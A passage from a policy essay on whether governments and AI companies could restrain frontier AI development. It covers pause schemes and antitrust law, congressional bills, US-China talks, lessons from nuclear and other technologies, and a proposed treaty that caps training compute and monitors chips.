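Felstead considers a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A company whose model failed would pause and notify the others, which would pause work on similar models until someone found a remedy. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, the scheme would be legal but weak. Firm commitments, monitoring and penalties would make it stronger, but they would also make a court more likely to find that the companies had made an illegal agreement. Because obeying a law is not a conspiracy,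 Congress could solve the problem by requiring companies to pause when their models reached specified abilities.

A law would also work like the binding vote in Hauser and colleagues' game, where shared pools survived once no single player could deplete them. The companies' requests for regulation are as consistent with people who expect Congress to do nothing as with people who would cooperate if they could be sure of one another.

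### What governments have proposed

In late September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but President Trump described it only as "morally binding". Basu calls it self-regulation. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented new products designed to make AI more independent.

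Congress was considering three main proposals in early December, none of which had become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will be about 23 times today's length by then.

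The United States and China have made similarly tentative progress. After their summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After meeting President Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

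None of this has yet required either government to give up anything, so the talks don't count as restraint. They can still matter, since negotiations over missiles also began long before any missile was destroyed.

### What carries over from earlier technologies

People who write about controlling AI often look to nuclear weapons for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is harder to detect, that private companies develop it, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

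The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and China may well see that offer the same way.

The nuclear comparison leaves out much of the useful record. The table compares AI with several technologies that people restrained.

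| What helped | Earlier example | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | CFCs | A small number of factories make nearly all advanced AI chips |
| Large equipment | Battleships | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| A simple rule | No use of poison gas | No agreed definition of a dangerous model |
| Little profit at stake | Mirror bacteria | Companies seeking values of over $1 trillion |
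| An acceptable substitute | Replacements for CFCs | People could keep using existing models |
| Proof of disposal | Chemical weapons | Nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone |

The need for chips is the main reason to think governments could restrain AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, and that only a few companies supply the memory and machines for making them. But once a model exists, anyone with a copy can run it on a few chips. The best freely available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

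South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs and let inspectors check, but a developer that deleted a dangerous model could never prove that no copy survived. Restraint therefore has to come before training, when the danger can only be predicted.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe a treaty that would try to do this. Like Barnett, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building it, possibly for decades.

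The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

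Sixteen such chips running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach the upper limit, so cheating on a small scale is impractical, but only while training methods stay the same. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a tenfold improvement would take between seven months and just over two years, after which the same chips would need only about five months to reach the same ability.

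For this reason the treaty would also restrict research. Officials would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers to discover secret work. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a new method can begin as an idea on a laptop, and AI systems are taking over more of the research.

An inspector looking for forbidden AI training might also see military secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. The X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory partly solved it for the INF Treaty. Engineers are trying to build an equivalent for chips, which would show whether someone was training a model or just running one. Barnett says these devices must advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. He also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties despite deep distrust.

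Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They also accept that it would delay useful technology, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Whether to expect restraint

The case against expecting restraint is that AI combines obstacles that no earlier example combined. The first developer of a much more powerful AI might hope to win before anyone could respond, whereas armies gave up gas because the enemy could respond in kind. An AI company also keeps much of its profit, while a country that cooled the planet would share the benefit with everyone. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to become dangerous, and Barrett and Dannenberg's players stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the threshold was. People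 who believe someone else will build the technology anyway also have a reason to join in. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has explained his own participation this way.

But Grace argues that a developer gains nothing by finishing first if it would lose control of the AI it built. Its leaders would suffer along with everyone else, whereas DuPont's managers faced no comparable harm when they polluted other people's water. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high enough risk of shared disaster makes the leading firm slow down out of self-interest. Governments could also limit training without taking away the AI that people already use, so a halt would sacrifice much less than giving up the whole technology.

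This argument depends on what the people in charge believe. A leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1% may continue when another who puts it at 30% would stop, even if they care equally about the future. So far the companies have behaved as if the danger justified delays of weeks but not of years. Their conduct gives little reason to expect a long halt without a law or treaty that binds their rivals, but it counts against the view that they will never give up any advantage.

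Before governments have to decide on a halt, they can make the easier choice to prepare for one. Barnett recommends that they track AI chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and pay for research on monitoring. For a fairly low cost now, these steps would preserve the option of stopping later. Even a government that thinks disaster unlikely could justify them as insurance. Refusing them would be better evidence of short-termism than refusing a treaty that could make a government lose its lead.
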